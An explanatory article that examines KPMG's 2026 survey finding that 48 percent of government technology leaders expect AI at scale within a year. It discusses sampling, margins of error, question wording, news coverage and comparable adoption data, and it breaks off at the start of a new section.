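# KPMG's finding that 48 percent of governments plan AI at scale within a year: what it measures and what it would take

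## What KPMG reported about governments and AI

The accounting and consulting network KPMG (2026) reported that 48 percent of the government technology leaders in its yearly survey expected to have artificial intelligence (AI) in routine use at scale within 12 months, and that 43 percent were hitting roadblocks as they tried to expand their AI work. Both figures come from the government and public sector edition of the *Global tech report 2026*, which is dated March 2026 and which KPMG posted online in April. On 27 April the Indian news agency ANI opened a story with the two percentages, and The Tribune published the story as *Nearly half of governments to deploy AI at scale*.

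KPMG is a group of legally separate firms that sell audit, tax and advisory services under one name. The group has more than 276,000 partners and employees in 138 countries and territories, according to its press release for the main report (KPMG, 2026). Governments are among its clients, and in the last pages of the government edition, KPMG offers to help them adopt and integrate AI.

For its main report, published on 22 January 2026, KPMG (2026) surveyed 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries and eight industries, including government. The questions were about technology in general, such as budgets, cybersecurity, cloud computing, data, staff and AI. KPMG also publishes editions for single sectors, with that sector's answers and comments from KPMG partners. The government edition draws on 115 respondents. Another edition covers technology companies (KPMG, 2026), and the previous round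 of the survey had its own government edition, *Unlocking government's technology future* (KPMG, 2024). KPMG did the research for the 2026 reports in 2025, so "today" in the results means some point in that year.

Only two pages of the government edition deal directly with moving AI from trials into routine use. The others cover budgets and returns, cybersecurity, data, skills and partnerships.

### The terms, in one benefits office

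KPMG uses the vocabulary of technology managers, which an example can help explain. An imaginary benefits office receives several thousand letters a week, including new claims, changes of address, complaints and medical certificates. Clerks open them and send each one to the right desk. Someone proposes that AI software do the sorting.

A *use case* is one specific job that an organization gives to an AI system, such as sorting letters. Drafting replies to the same letters would be a separate use case, even if the organization bought both tools from one supplier.

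A *pilot*, which KPMG also calls a proof of concept, is a limited trial to see whether an AI system works before anyone depends on it. The office might run the software for six weeks on scanned copies of one team's post while the clerks go on sorting as before, and then compare the results. Even if the software sent half the complaints to the wrong desk, claimants wouldn't be affected, because the post would still go where the clerks sent it.

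*Production* means routine use in real work. The office reaches this stage when the software routes its letters and the clerks have moved on to other tasks. A mistake can then delay somebody's payment. *At scale* means the organization uses AI routinely across much of its work. KPMG sets no numerical threshold, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether, say, a single sorting tool in every branch would qualify.

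An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using other software. The sorting tool only chooses which desk a claim goes to, while an agent could detect that the claim is incomplete, look up the claimant's file, write to ask for the missing payslip and set a reminder for two weeks later. Nearly eight in ten government respondents told KPMG they were already embedding agents in their workflows, products and services.

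To look up that file, the agent would need access to the office's payments database, which dates from the 1990s. This is a *legacy system*, meaning old software or hardware that still runs a service and is costly to maintain or connect. In KPMG's survey, 40 percent of government respondents said they would spend more than 40 percent of their technology budget on maintenance. An ANI report in The Tribune misstated this as about 40 percent of budgets going to maintenance. Although 89 percent of respondents described their organizations as innovators or fast followers, KPMG thinks most of them are busier maintaining and modernizing what they have than transforming it.

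### From 9 percent to 48 percent

The 48 percent comes from a question in which KPMG asked respondents which of four descriptions best fitted their organization's use of AI at the time, and which one they expected to fit in 12 months. The table lists these adoption stages in shortened wording and shows how the benefits office might look at each.

| Adoption stage | The benefits office at this stage | Today | In 12 months |
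|---|---|---|---|
| Top: AI use cases in production at scale, with returns across several of them | Letter sorting, reply drafting and other tools run daily in most departments, and several have paid off | 9% | 48% |
| Second: strategic investment, with some use cases active across the organization and returning value | Letter sorting and one or two other tools run daily and save time; much else is in preparation | 60% | 44% |
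| Third: several pilots and a few isolated use cases in production, with no return yet | One branch sorts its post with the software, other pilots are under way, and no savings have appeared | 25% | 7% |
| Lowest: a few pilots, and some use cases identified | A six-week trial on one team's post, and a list of ideas | 7% | 1% |

The column for today adds up to 101 because of rounding. "Returns" means return on investment (ROI), the benefit gained compared with the money spent. In the main report, KPMG counts cost savings, efficiency, productivity and reduced risk toward ROI, as well as revenue. If ROI covered only revenue, the top stage would make little sense for a benefits office, because it doesn't sell anything.

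Respondents expected the share of organizations at the top stage to grow more than fivefold in a year, from 9 percent to 48 percent. Among the 115 respondents, that is a rise from about 10 to about 55. The 48 percent figure alone doesn't show the size of this change. If the starting share had been 45 percent, the same figure would have meant almost no growth.

KPMG did not publish how individual respondents expected to move between stages, but the totals allow a rough reconstruction. If nobody expected to slip back or skip a stage, the 39 percentage points that the top stage gains must all come from the second stage, so roughly two out of three organizations there expected to move up within the year. Nearly every organization in the third stage would also have to move up to replace them. If some respondents did expect to skip a stage, fewer organizations would be moving, but some would have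 further to go.

The governments' optimism was not unusual for the survey. Across all eight industries, KPMG found that 24 percent of respondents were at the top stage and 68 percent expected to be there a year later. Technology companies were even more optimistic. In KPMG's technology edition, 10 percent were at the top stage and 74 percent expected to reach it.

The 43 percent comes from a different question, about the state of each organization's strategy for AI and automation. These respondents said their strategy had funding and support but was hitting blocks with scaling up, an answer chosen by 35 percent across all industries. They were describing their current situation, whereas the 48 percent is a forecast, and one person could easily belong to both groups. When KPMG (2026) posted the edition on its China site, Stanley Sum, a head of technology consulting there, called the combination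 a dilemma.

### The obstacles and the advice

The web page for the government edition lists governance, talent constraints, data maturity and organizational silos as the barriers to scaling AI (KPMG, 2026). The edition itself goes into more detail and includes a separate chapter on security.

Throughout the report, KPMG describes governments struggling to integrate their data across functions, departments and the outside organizations they work with. Only 37 percent of respondents claimed a high level of maturity in managing data. In the benefits office, a claimant's address might be in one system and her medical certificate in another department's, with her name spelled differently in each. The office lacks *interoperability*, the ability of separate systems to exchange data and interpret it in the same way. KPMG expects many governments to spend the coming year working on this.

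Many respondents have ideas for what they would like to build but lack people with the skills to build it. Eighty-six percent thought managing AI agents would become an important skill within five years. Three-quarters planned to widen their partnerships with outside organizations, partly to get expertise they do not have.

KPMG also blames the way governments divide money and responsibility. Dean Grandy, its global head of government, argues that new technology has to scale on a shared platform that serves the whole organization and the types of work many departments have in common. He calls this "really hard to do" while each department has its own priorities and funding. For example, the tax office and the licensing authority both have letters to sort, but with separate budgets each would probably run its own pilot and buy its own tool.

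The last obstacle is security. Respondents worried about cyberattacks as they adopted AI, and fewer than four in ten considered their own cybersecurity mature. Concerns about data protection and security were also their top barrier to working with other organizations on new technology, just ahead of geopolitical tensions.

KPMG ends with five recommendations, which concern government technology as a whole and not only AI. It says governments should build partnerships that provide the capabilities, capacity and tools they lack. They should also put the "customer" at the core, starting from better outcomes and services for the people they serve instead of from processes and systems. The benefits office would then aim to answer claimants sooner, with faster sorting as one way to do so. Third, governments should find commonality by breaking down the barriers between functions, between departments,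 and between the public and private sectors, so that pilots can spread quickly and people take up the results. Fourth, they should focus on data, improving access to integrated, high-quality data with the necessary security and governance. Finally, their leaders should be bold, encouraging experiments and raising their ambitions as far as they can without putting public trust in institutions at risk.

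## Working out what the 48 percent counts

The 48 percent is a share of 115 people, but news stories reported it as a share of governments. How much it tells us about governments depends on who the 115 were, how KPMG found them, what they agreed to and when. KPMG has published enough to answer some of these questions, and arithmetic helps with the rest, though a few points remain open.

### Who answered

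The respondents were technology leaders, such as chief information officers and chief data officers, and each described their own organization, which could be a national ministry, a tax agency or a large city. KPMG does not break the group down by type of body or level of government, and the government edition does not list countries, using only the phrase "around the world". Several respondents may therefore come from the same country, and the 55 or so who reported plans for AI at scale within a year may represent far fewer national governments.

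KPMG gives more detail about respondents in other editions. The energy edition gives the number of countries and territories (22) and the number of respondents from each branch, including 62 from power and utilities and 40 from renewables. The technology edition gives the share of respondents in each region, with 38 percent in the Americas, 37 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 25 percent in Asia-Pacific.

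The gap matters because optimism varied by country. In the US results, which KPMG (2026) published separately, 79 percent of respondents expected to be at the top stage in 12 months, compared with 68 percent in the whole survey. About 26 of the 648 US respondents (4 percent) worked in government. KPMG's published material doesn't establish whether all of them are among the 115 government respondents, but if they are, more than a fifth of the government sample comes from the United States.

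Respondents' rank may also affect their answers. Half of all respondents in the main survey were top managers, and most of the others were directors. KPMG found that 80 percent of the top managers reported a clear AI strategy for the whole organization, compared with 68 percent of senior technology managers. The two groups mostly came from different organizations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that top managers take a more favorable view. In the benefits office, the chief information officer might report letter sorting as "in production" while the head of the post room still considers it a trial. KPMG does not mention checking such answers against records or with colleagues.

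### Which bodies they worked for

KPMG's government edition describes the respondents' organizations as having annual revenues above US$1 billion, while the main report sets the floor for the whole survey at US$100 million. Government made up 8 percent of the main report's 2,500 respondents, or about 200 people. The government edition has 115, so roughly 85 seem to be missing from it.

KPMG may have left out the smaller bodies, but its editions for other industries give mixed evidence. The technology edition fits this explanation, since it covers just over 155 leaders of companies with US$1 billion or more, out of about 275 people from technology and telecoms. (KPMG may also have set the telecoms companies aside.) The energy and manufacturing editions fit less well. Both use the same sentence about US$1 billion, yet each counts 258 respondents, about as many as the industry's whole group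 in the main survey. Either nobody from those two industries worked for a company below US$1 billion, or the sentence is standard text that KPMG pastes into each edition. If it is standard text, something else explains the missing 85.

The meaning of "revenue" is also unclear for a ministry. Suppose the benefits office pays out US$3 billion a year, costs US$150 million to run and sells nothing. In the literal sense, it has no revenue. If revenue means all the money that parliament grants it, the office easily passes both thresholds. If only running costs count, it passes the lower threshold but not the higher one. The web page for the life sciences edition of KPMG's *Global tech report 2026* (2026) gives the condition for the same survey as "annual operating budgets or revenues above US$100 million", which would make more sense for a public body. The government edition mentions only revenues.

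Whatever the threshold was, the sample includes many big spenders. Thirty-six percent of the government respondents told KPMG they would spend more than US$100 million on digital technologies this year. The 48 percent is therefore not a reliable guide to small towns, where the share could be higher or lower. Across all industries, smaller organizations reported higher returns on technology than the average, which KPMG attributes to fewer silos and quicker approvals.

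### How far chance could move the figures

Even a perfectly run survey of 115 people would miss the true figure by some distance, simply because a different 115 would have answered differently. The margin of error measures how large that miss is likely to be. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The product *p* × (1 − *p*) measures how divided the answers are and is largest when they split evenly. Dividing by *n* makes the margin shrink as the sample grows, but because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, which means that if KPMG repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share.

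For a random sample of 115, the 95 percent margin of error on the 48 percent would be 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 115), or about 9 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 39 to 57 percent.

About 10 people, or 9 percent, placed themselves at the top stage at the time of the survey. The simple margin-of-error formula works badly for such small counts because it gives a symmetrical range around a percentage that cannot fall below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, runs from roughly 5 to 15 percent.

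Given these ranges, the jump from 9 to 48 percent is far too large to be an accident of sampling, and so is the 20-point gap between governments and the survey as a whole. But the true share behind "nearly half" could just as well be two in five or a little over half. Slightly more respondents expected to be at the top stage (48 percent) than at the one below (44 percent), but that difference is too small to interpret.

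If several respondents work for the same government, the margin of error is wider. Colleagues share budgets, suppliers and political leaders, so a second answer from the same government adds less information than one from another government. Statisticians measure this similarity on a scale from 0, where colleagues' answers are no more alike than strangers', to 1, where colleagues always agree. Suppose the 115 respondents came from 23 governments, five from each, with a similarity of 0.2. The sample would then be equivalent to 115 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 64 independent answers, and the margin would grow from 9 points to 12. This example uses invented numbers because the real ones would require the missing country list.

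All of this assumes that KPMG drew its respondents at random, meaning that every large public body had a known chance of selection. In its notes on method, KPMG doesn't give a response rate or say how it recruited people. The counts suggest that it used quotas. Five of the eight industries each make up 10 percent of the main survey, and a random draw would be unlikely to produce exactly 258 respondents in both energy and manufacturing. Quotas are normal in business surveys, but they don't produce a random sample.

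A margin of error accounts for chance in who is sampled, but not for some kinds of people being more likely to take part. Imagine 1,000 large public bodies, of which 300 expect to reach the top stage. A research firm invites all of them. Officials with good news about AI are more willing to answer a technology survey, so 20 percent of the 300 reply, compared with 10 percent of the other 700. The firm receives 60 optimistic answers and 70 others, so it reports 46 percent when the true figure is 30 percent. The margin of error is about 9 points, too small to include the true figure. Inviting ten times as many bodies, with the same proportions and response rates, would shrink the margin without reducing the error.

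The bias could also run in the other direction if the officials who work most on AI were too busy to answer the survey. So the 9 points are best treated as the minimum uncertainty, and KPMG's published material gives no way to tell how much larger it is.

### What respondents agreed to

KPMG asked respondents for their organization's current level of AI adoption and then "where do you expect to be in 12 months?" An expectation is weaker than a plan. A plan for the benefits office would include a budget, a date for switching on the software and someone responsible for doing it. Its chief information officer could expect the office to reach the top stage next year without any of these, perhaps only because she feels that things are moving fast.

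The answer she would tick also joins two conditions. The organization must be putting AI use cases into production at scale and getting returns across several of them. Survey designers call this a double-barrelled item, and people who meet only one condition have no accurate answer to choose. If the office had AI in every department but couldn't show that it saved anything, none of the four adoption stages would describe it. The top stage requires returns, the next has only "some" use cases running, and the others are about trials and isolated uses. Some people in that position probably ticked the top answer because they had the scale, while others ticked a lower one because they lacked the returns.

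In its key findings, KPMG shortens the answer to "deploying AI use cases into production at scale" and leaves out the mention of returns. If respondents read the full wording carefully, the share expecting scale would be higher than 48 percent, because some would expect scale without returns. If they read it quickly, the 48 percent includes people with no expectation about returns. "Deploying" is also ambiguous, because it can describe an office halfway through a rollout or one that finished last year.

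The wording of a question can change such a figure a lot. In the same survey, KPMG also asked how mature organizations were in ten areas of technology, including AI and automation. Across all industries, 10 percent called their AI and automation "fully scaled", while 24 percent chose the top stage in the question about AI adoption, even though both questions are about AI at scale in the same year.

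The adoption question also had a fifth possible answer, "Not implemented", which KPMG lists below the four stages in its US results. 1 percent of US respondents chose it. The government edition omits it. One official may have picked it or skipped the question, since the published shares for "today" correspond to whole numbers of people if 114 answered, but not if 115 did. This doesn't affect the 48 percent.

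### When the 12 months began

KPMG surveyed the US respondents in July and August 2025. If it surveyed the other respondents at the same time, the 12 months ended in the summer of 2026.

KPMG's main report gives a later deadline, treating the same question as a forecast for "the end of 2026". A heading in the US results extends the period to "2026-2027". The Tribune reported on 27 April 2026 that governments would deploy AI "within the next 12 months", which readers would naturally take to mean by April 2027. The same set of answers has therefore been given deadlines about nine months apart. By early December 2026, the earliest had passed and KPMG's own was less than four weeks away.

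The starting figure of 9 percent "today" was also probably eight or nine months old when the government edition reached the news. By then, some of the change that respondents expected could already have happened, or failed to happen.

### What the 43 percent counts

The 43 percent comes from the question about maturity in ten areas of technology. For each area, KPMG offered seven answers ranging from no active focus to fully scaled, and "hitting blocks with scaling-up" was the third highest.

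The other 57 percent were not necessarily free of trouble. Some were on track or fully scaled. But organizations whose leaders would not pay for AI, or that were still designing their strategy, also faced an obstacle, and they would have chosen a lower answer that left them out of the 43 percent. Across the whole survey, 52 percent of organizations were on track or fully scaled in AI and automation, 35 percent were hitting blocks, and the rest were further back. KPMG has not published that full breakdown for governments, only the 43 percent.

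The share of governments "hitting blocks" is 43 percent, 8 points above the average. With 115 respondents, the margin of error is again about 9 points, so even a random sample would leave some doubt that the difference is real. There is also no earlier figure to compare it with, because the split between "on track" and "hitting blocks" is new in the 2025 survey, according to a KPMG note on its US results.

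The overlap between the 43 percent and the 48 percent could be anywhere from zero to the whole of the smaller group. If the two answers were unrelated, about 24 of the 115 people would have given both, in effect saying that they were stuck now but expected to have AI at scale within a year. KPMG has the data to count them but has not published the figure, which would show how much of the optimism comes from organizations that already know what obstacles they face.

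### What the news coverage changed

Both KPMG and the news outlets that reported its findings changed the wording. In its January press release, KPMG (2026) wrote that 68 percent of all surveyed organizations "aim" to reach the highest level, although the survey had asked what they expected. ANI then used "plan". New Kerala's *Governments Eye AI at Scale but Face Major Execution Barriers* (2026) repeated the ANI story and added a summary that described the organizations as governments.

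| Where the wording appears | Whose future it is | Verb | What is to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question and top answer | The respondent's organization | expect | AI in production at scale, with returns across several use cases |
| Key findings of the government edition (KPMG) | The respondents | will be deploying | AI in production at scale |
| ANI story in The Tribune | Government organizations | plan | AI in production at scale |
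| Summary in New Kerala | Governments | plan | AI at scale |

Each change is small and might seem defensible on its own, but together they turn the expectations of about 55 officials into the plans of nearly half the world's governments and drop the condition about returns.

The error in the maintenance figure was different. ANI reported a share of respondents, around 40 percent, as a share of budgets. New Kerala wrote in its summary that the money goes to "legacy systems", but maintenance covers newer systems too.

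KPMG found that 40 percent of organizations spend more than 40 percent of their budgets on maintenance. From that alone, the average share could be as low as 16 percent, if those organizations are barely over the line and the others spend nothing, or as high as 64 percent, if they spend everything and the others are just under it. ANI's number is still close to the average that can be estimated from KPMG's government edition, which shows how many respondents fell into each band of spending for the 2025 fiscal year. Taking the middle of each band gives a rough estimate of 38 percent. KPMG's published average for all industries was 35 percent, so by this measure governments spend only a slightly larger share of their budgets on maintenance than companies do.

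The Tribune states under the story that it published the text as received and takes no responsibility for its accuracy. If the several outlets carrying the same percentages all took the text from one agency, their agreement doesn't confirm the figures. KPMG has also reported another 48 percent for governments, which is unrelated to AI at scale. It comes from an older survey of 2,100 executives, covered by GovTech, a US site about technology in government, in which 48 percent of government respondents linked their digital projects to feedback from the public.

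### What KPMG sells

KPMG earns money from governments that want help with technology. In the foreword to the government edition, it encourages readers to contact their local KPMG firm to discuss their "unique challenges and opportunities". The offer of help at the end also covers cloud technology and alliances with technology companies. Beside that offer, KPMG promotes KPMG Velocity, which it describes as a platform with AI-enabled products and services for organizations going through change. The main report closes with a full-page advertisement for Velocity.

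Both headline figures suit that business. Governments may worry about falling behind when they read that half their peers will have AI at scale within a year, and may look for someone to remove the roadblocks they read about. KPMG also seeks the partnerships it recommends to governments.

None of this is evidence that the numbers are false. KPMG published unflattering results, including the 9 percent at the top stage, and in the main report it asks whether organizations can realistically advance so far in a single year. As a firm that advises governments, it would also risk its reputation by inventing survey results. Its interest is more likely to have affected which questions it asked, which answers it offered and which results it put on the first page. If KPMG had led with the 9 percent, the headline would have been much more sober.

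It seems reasonable to accept that about 55 of 115 officials gave this answer, but to be warier of the conclusions KPMG draws from it. The advice to find outside partners deserves the most caution, since KPMG would profit if governments followed it. It may still be good advice, but a public body deciding whether to hire consultants should want support for it from someone other than a consultant.

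## Judging a forecast made a year ahead

The simplest way to test the 48 percent figure would be to find public bodies that once expected to have AI at scale within a year and count how many did. KPMG has not published such a count. Its earlier surveys and other organizations' surveys of businesses offer some indirect evidence, most of which suggests that adoption grew less than respondents expected.

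### KPMG's results in 2024 and 2025

For all industries together, KPMG gives the adoption stages for two survey years and the forecast for a third.

| Adoption stage, all industries | 2024 | 2025 | Expected by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top: production at scale, with returns across several use cases | 31% | 24% | 68% |
| Second: some use cases active across the organization and returning value | 43% | 50% | 29% |
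| Third: several pilots, no return yet | 20% | 21% | 3% |
| Lowest: a few pilots | 6% | 5% | about 0% |

The top share fell by 7 percentage points between the two surveys, and respondents then expected it to rise by 44 points in a year.

The fall doesn't show that any organization went backwards, though KPMG calls it a setback. KPMG surveyed 2,450 people in 2024 and slightly more in 2025, and it doesn't say they were the same people or came from the same organizations. Suppose that in 2024 it surveyed the benefits office, which had reached the top stage, and in 2025 it instead surveyed a tax office that had just begun its first pilots. The share at the top stage would fall even if neither office had moved back a stage. To detect a real decline, KPMG would need to survey the same organizations each year (a panel).

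Chance alone would rarely produce a 7-point fall in random samples of this size, so something else probably changed. The mix of industries may be one cause. Governments grew from 5 percent of the sample in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025, but even with only 9 percent of them at the top stage, that growth would account for only about half a point of the fall.

Respondents may also have become stricter about what counts as "at scale." A manager who used that label for three AI tools in 2024 might have chosen a lower stage for the same tools a year later, after seeing what other organizations had done. If standards keep rising, the share reporting AI at scale could fall short of the forecast again in 2026, even while organizations use much more AI.

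The 2024 results can't be used to calculate how often forecasts come true, because they include no earlier forecast to compare with the 24 percent. In the *Global tech report 2024*, KPMG (2024) asked which stage described an organization's current use of AI, but reported no expected stage for the following year.

### Expectations and track records

Respondents to KPMG's 2025 survey were optimistic about technology well beyond AI. Across the ten technology areas KPMG asked about, an average of 11 percent said their organization was at the top level of maturity, and 50 percent expected it to be there by the end of 2026.

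By the same average, 62 percent expected to climb one level in the year, 17 percent two or more, and 21 percent expected no change. Those shares add up to 100, so almost nobody expected to move down. Organizations do sometimes move down, for example when a budget shrinks or a supplier drops a product.

The forecasts also had surprisingly little to do with how organizations had done so far. Among early adopters of technology, 69 percent expected to reach the top AI stage, compared with 65 percent of slow followers. Organizations that often had to give up new investments because of technical debt, the cost of fixing earlier shortcuts in their systems, expected bigger leaps in maturity than those that rarely did. This may be partly because organizations that start from a lower level have more room to climb. But KPMG sees a risk that they are underestimating the problem, and that seems a fair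 reading.

### What governments said about AI in 2024

KPMG's 2024 survey included 118 government respondents, about as many as the 115 in the 2026 edition. When KPMG asked how they were experimenting with AI, 45 percent said they used controlled groups or centers of excellence with staff from every department. Another 25 percent left the choice of experiments to a dedicated AI team that consulted other staff, and 24 percent encouraged their whole workforce to experiment within set rules. About two-thirds expected to invest in AI and automation within a year.

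None of these answers corresponds to an adoption stage. A ministry with a controlled group might have no AI in routine use, or it might already run a dozen AI tools and use the group to test the next one. A ministry that expects to invest could spend the money and still be running pilots a year later.

In 2024, 28 percent of the government respondents said they were proactively progressing against their strategy for AI and automation and continually evolving it. That figure is not directly comparable with the 9 percent at the top stage in 2025, because a government body can make good progress on a strategy long before it has AI at scale.

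### Research on optimistic planning

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their honors theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted 49 days on average, still a week less than they needed.

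In further experiments, the researchers found that people predict by imagining the steps of the task ahead and pay little attention to how long earlier tasks took. When they do remember a delay, they tend to blame it on something unusual that won't happen again. The bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the prediction they were making.

The chief information officer of the benefits office could easily make the same mistake. She is more likely to picture buying the licenses, training the clerks and switching on the software than a data protection review that comes back with questions or a losing bidder who challenges the contract. She would do better to look up how long the office's last five systems took to get from pilot to routine use and base her forecast on those times.

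The 30 percent figure does not apply directly to governments, since a thesis is one person's work and has a clear end. Buehler and his colleagues also found that people were not overoptimistic about other people's tasks, and a chief information officer's forecast is partly about work others will do. Still, KPMG's respondents were describing organizations they help to run, and they faced no penalty for being wrong.

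### A survey that can check its own forecasts

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The survey goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a pool of 1.2 million, and each business answers every twelve weeks, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Six months later, anyone can compare the share that expected to use AI with the share that did.

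Highfill and Samuels (2026) made this comparison in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. At first, businesses took up AI more slowly than they had expected. Use then grew faster than expected for a short period, and recently expectations and outcomes have been close. The news site TechInformed gives some of the paper's numbers. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent over six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

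The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between plans and use for early 2025. About 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the share using it had reached that level by the end of June.

In more recent figures, AI use is slightly above what businesses had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) reports in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI in the next six months. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6 percent were using it in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025. Willison calculated that an average of 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI over the latest six surveys.

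Comparisons over longer periods need care because the Census Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", which covers much more. Since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

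Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their use of AI, but they predicted small changes, so their accuracy offers only limited reassurance about the 48 percent. Around the turn of the year, 18 percent of firms used AI and the expected share six months later was 22 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. A forecast of no change would have been only about 3 points off. KPMG's government respondents expected a rise of 39 points in a year.

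The Census Bureau's standard for AI use is also much easier to meet than KPMG's top stage. The Bureau counts a business as a user if it used AI for anything in the last two weeks, so one employee drafting advertisements with a chatbot could be enough.

The expected and actual shares can match exactly even when many individual forecasts are wrong. Suppose that, out of a hundred businesses, ten expect to start using AI and don't, while ten others start without having expected to. The total is right, although twenty businesses were wrong. Because businesses answer repeatedly, the Census Bureau could check for such errors by linking each business's answers over time.

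Forecasts of AI's returns have less support than forecasts of its use. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI with what later happened in their industries, and found that the two did not consistently match. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that executives reported little effect from AI over the previous three years but predicted sizable effects over the next three.

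### Reasons to expect a faster rise

Past adoption rates could be a poor guide to 2026. AI systems became much more capable during the year, so a task the software could not do when KPMG ran its survey in 2025 may be easy for it now. An organization that had already prepared its data and trained its staff could then move several stalled pilots into routine use in a few months.

AI can also spread through an organization faster than most earlier technology. A government that wants a new payments system has to build it, transfer its records and retrain staff. An AI assistant that comes with the office software can reach thousands of employees as soon as the government buys the licenses. KPMG makes a similar point about subscription services and AI agents that software companies build into products their customers already use. Some respondents might count giving every employee an assistant as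 AI at scale.

AI adoption has sometimes grown very fast. In KPMG's survey of 130 leaders at large US organizations, the share with deployed AI agents rose from 11 to 42 percent in six months of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *From ‘fear factor’ to ‘cognitive fatigue’*). That 31-point rise is close to what governments expected over a year. However, an organization can deploy an agent in a single team, and the survey question did not require the agent to have produced returns.

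Growth looks slower when the question is about scale. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with revenues above US$1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share stayed at 22 percent among smaller organizations. The 13-point gain among larger organizations is substantial, but it is a third of the gain that KPMG's government respondents expected, and "scaling" can describe work that is still under way.

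A high growth rate also adds few percentage points when the starting share is small. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI, as measured by the older Census question, grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. If the share of governments at the top stage grew at that rate, it would rise from 9 percent to about 15 percent in a year.

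### The quarterly Global AI Pulse

In 2026 KPMG also began a quarterly survey of AI use, the Global AI Pulse, but it doesn't cover governments, so it can't be used to follow the forecast. *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (KPMG, 2026) gives results for eight sectors, from technology to real estate, and government is not one of them. The second-quarter results cover the same sectors.

KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in April and May. Many worked in finance, marketing or human resources, whereas the yearly survey is for technology executives. The Pulse also asked respondents to choose among six phases, from early research to "established ROI". These phases separate wide use from proven returns, which the yearly survey combines in its top stage.

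Between the first and second quarters, the share of organizations in the "driving adoption" phase, which means embedding AI across the organization, rose from 13 to 22 percent, while the share with established ROI went from 8 to 7 percent. Yet 76 percent in the same survey agreed that AI was delivering meaningful business value, so the result depends heavily on how much proof a question requires.

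These figures also cast some doubt on the forecast that 68 percent of organizations in all industries would reach the top stage by the end of 2026. In the spring, 29 percent were in the two most advanced phases of the Pulse. The total rises to 51 percent with the next phase down, in which organizations are still scaling the technology. The samples and questions differ too much for a strict test, and respondents still had about seven months left. But 49 percent of organizations said they had delayed or scaled back AI agents because the costs had begun to outweigh the value.

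KPMG (2026) surveyed 2,131 leaders between 23 July and 26 August for its third-quarter round. The web page for that round does not report the share of leaders in each phase or any figures for governments.

### If only part of the rise happens

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the success rate. If a fraction *f* of the expected 39-point rise happens, the share of governments at the top stage will be

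9 + *f* × 39 percent

The table is an illustration, not a prediction.

| Part of the expected rise that happens | Share at the top stage | Number among 115 organizations |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | about 19% | about 22 |
| Half | about 29% | about 33 |
| All of it | 48% | about 55 |

Even in the first row, the share at the top stage would double in a year. That would be fast progress by most standards, but the forecast of "nearly half of governments" would still be badly wrong.

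Evidence from businesses gives a rough idea of which row is more realistic. US businesses in late 2023 achieved about half the growth they expected, and a gain of 13 points, like the one McKinsey found at large organizations, would be a third of the rise governments expect. A rise of between a quarter and a half of the expected 39 points therefore seems more plausible than the full amount, although none of this evidence comes from governments. A fall is also possible, as KPMG's results for 2025 show. The next edition of the tech report will be the first chance to check, if KPMG asks the same question and publishes the answer for governments separately.

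## Counting what governments have in use

Checking KPMG's forecast requires records of the AI that governments actually use. These records exist, but they count different things, so a government can look advanced by one count and barely started by another.

### Four measures of scale

Suppose the benefits office has 2,000 employees and receives an AI assistant with the latest version of its office software. A few months later, it could report on its use of AI in four ways.

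| Measure | What to count | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff who can open the tool | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Regular use | Staff who use it at least once a week | 500 of 2,000 |
| Use cases in production | Jobs for which the office routinely relies on AI | 2 (summarizing meetings, drafting staff notices) |
| Share of cases handled | Letters, claims or calls that AI deals with, out of all that arrive | 0 of 5,000 letters a week |

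The office could truthfully announce that it had given AI to its whole workforce, but clerks would still open and sort every letter, and claimants would wait as long as before.

Access is the easiest measure to report because it reaches 100 percent the day the office switches on the licenses. To count regular users, the office needs usage logs and has to choose a period, since more people will have used the tool this month than today. The number who have ever tried it can only go up.

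The number of use cases depends on how finely the office divides its work. It could list letter sorting once, or once for each of its twelve branches. Before it can report the share of cases handled by software, it also has to decide what "handled" means. Software that suggests a desk for each letter and waits for a clerk to confirm does less than software that sends the letter there itself.

The count of use cases is the closest measure of KPMG's top stage, but it doesn't show how much of the office's work each use case covers. The office also needs the share of cases handled to measure that.

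### How many countries use any AI

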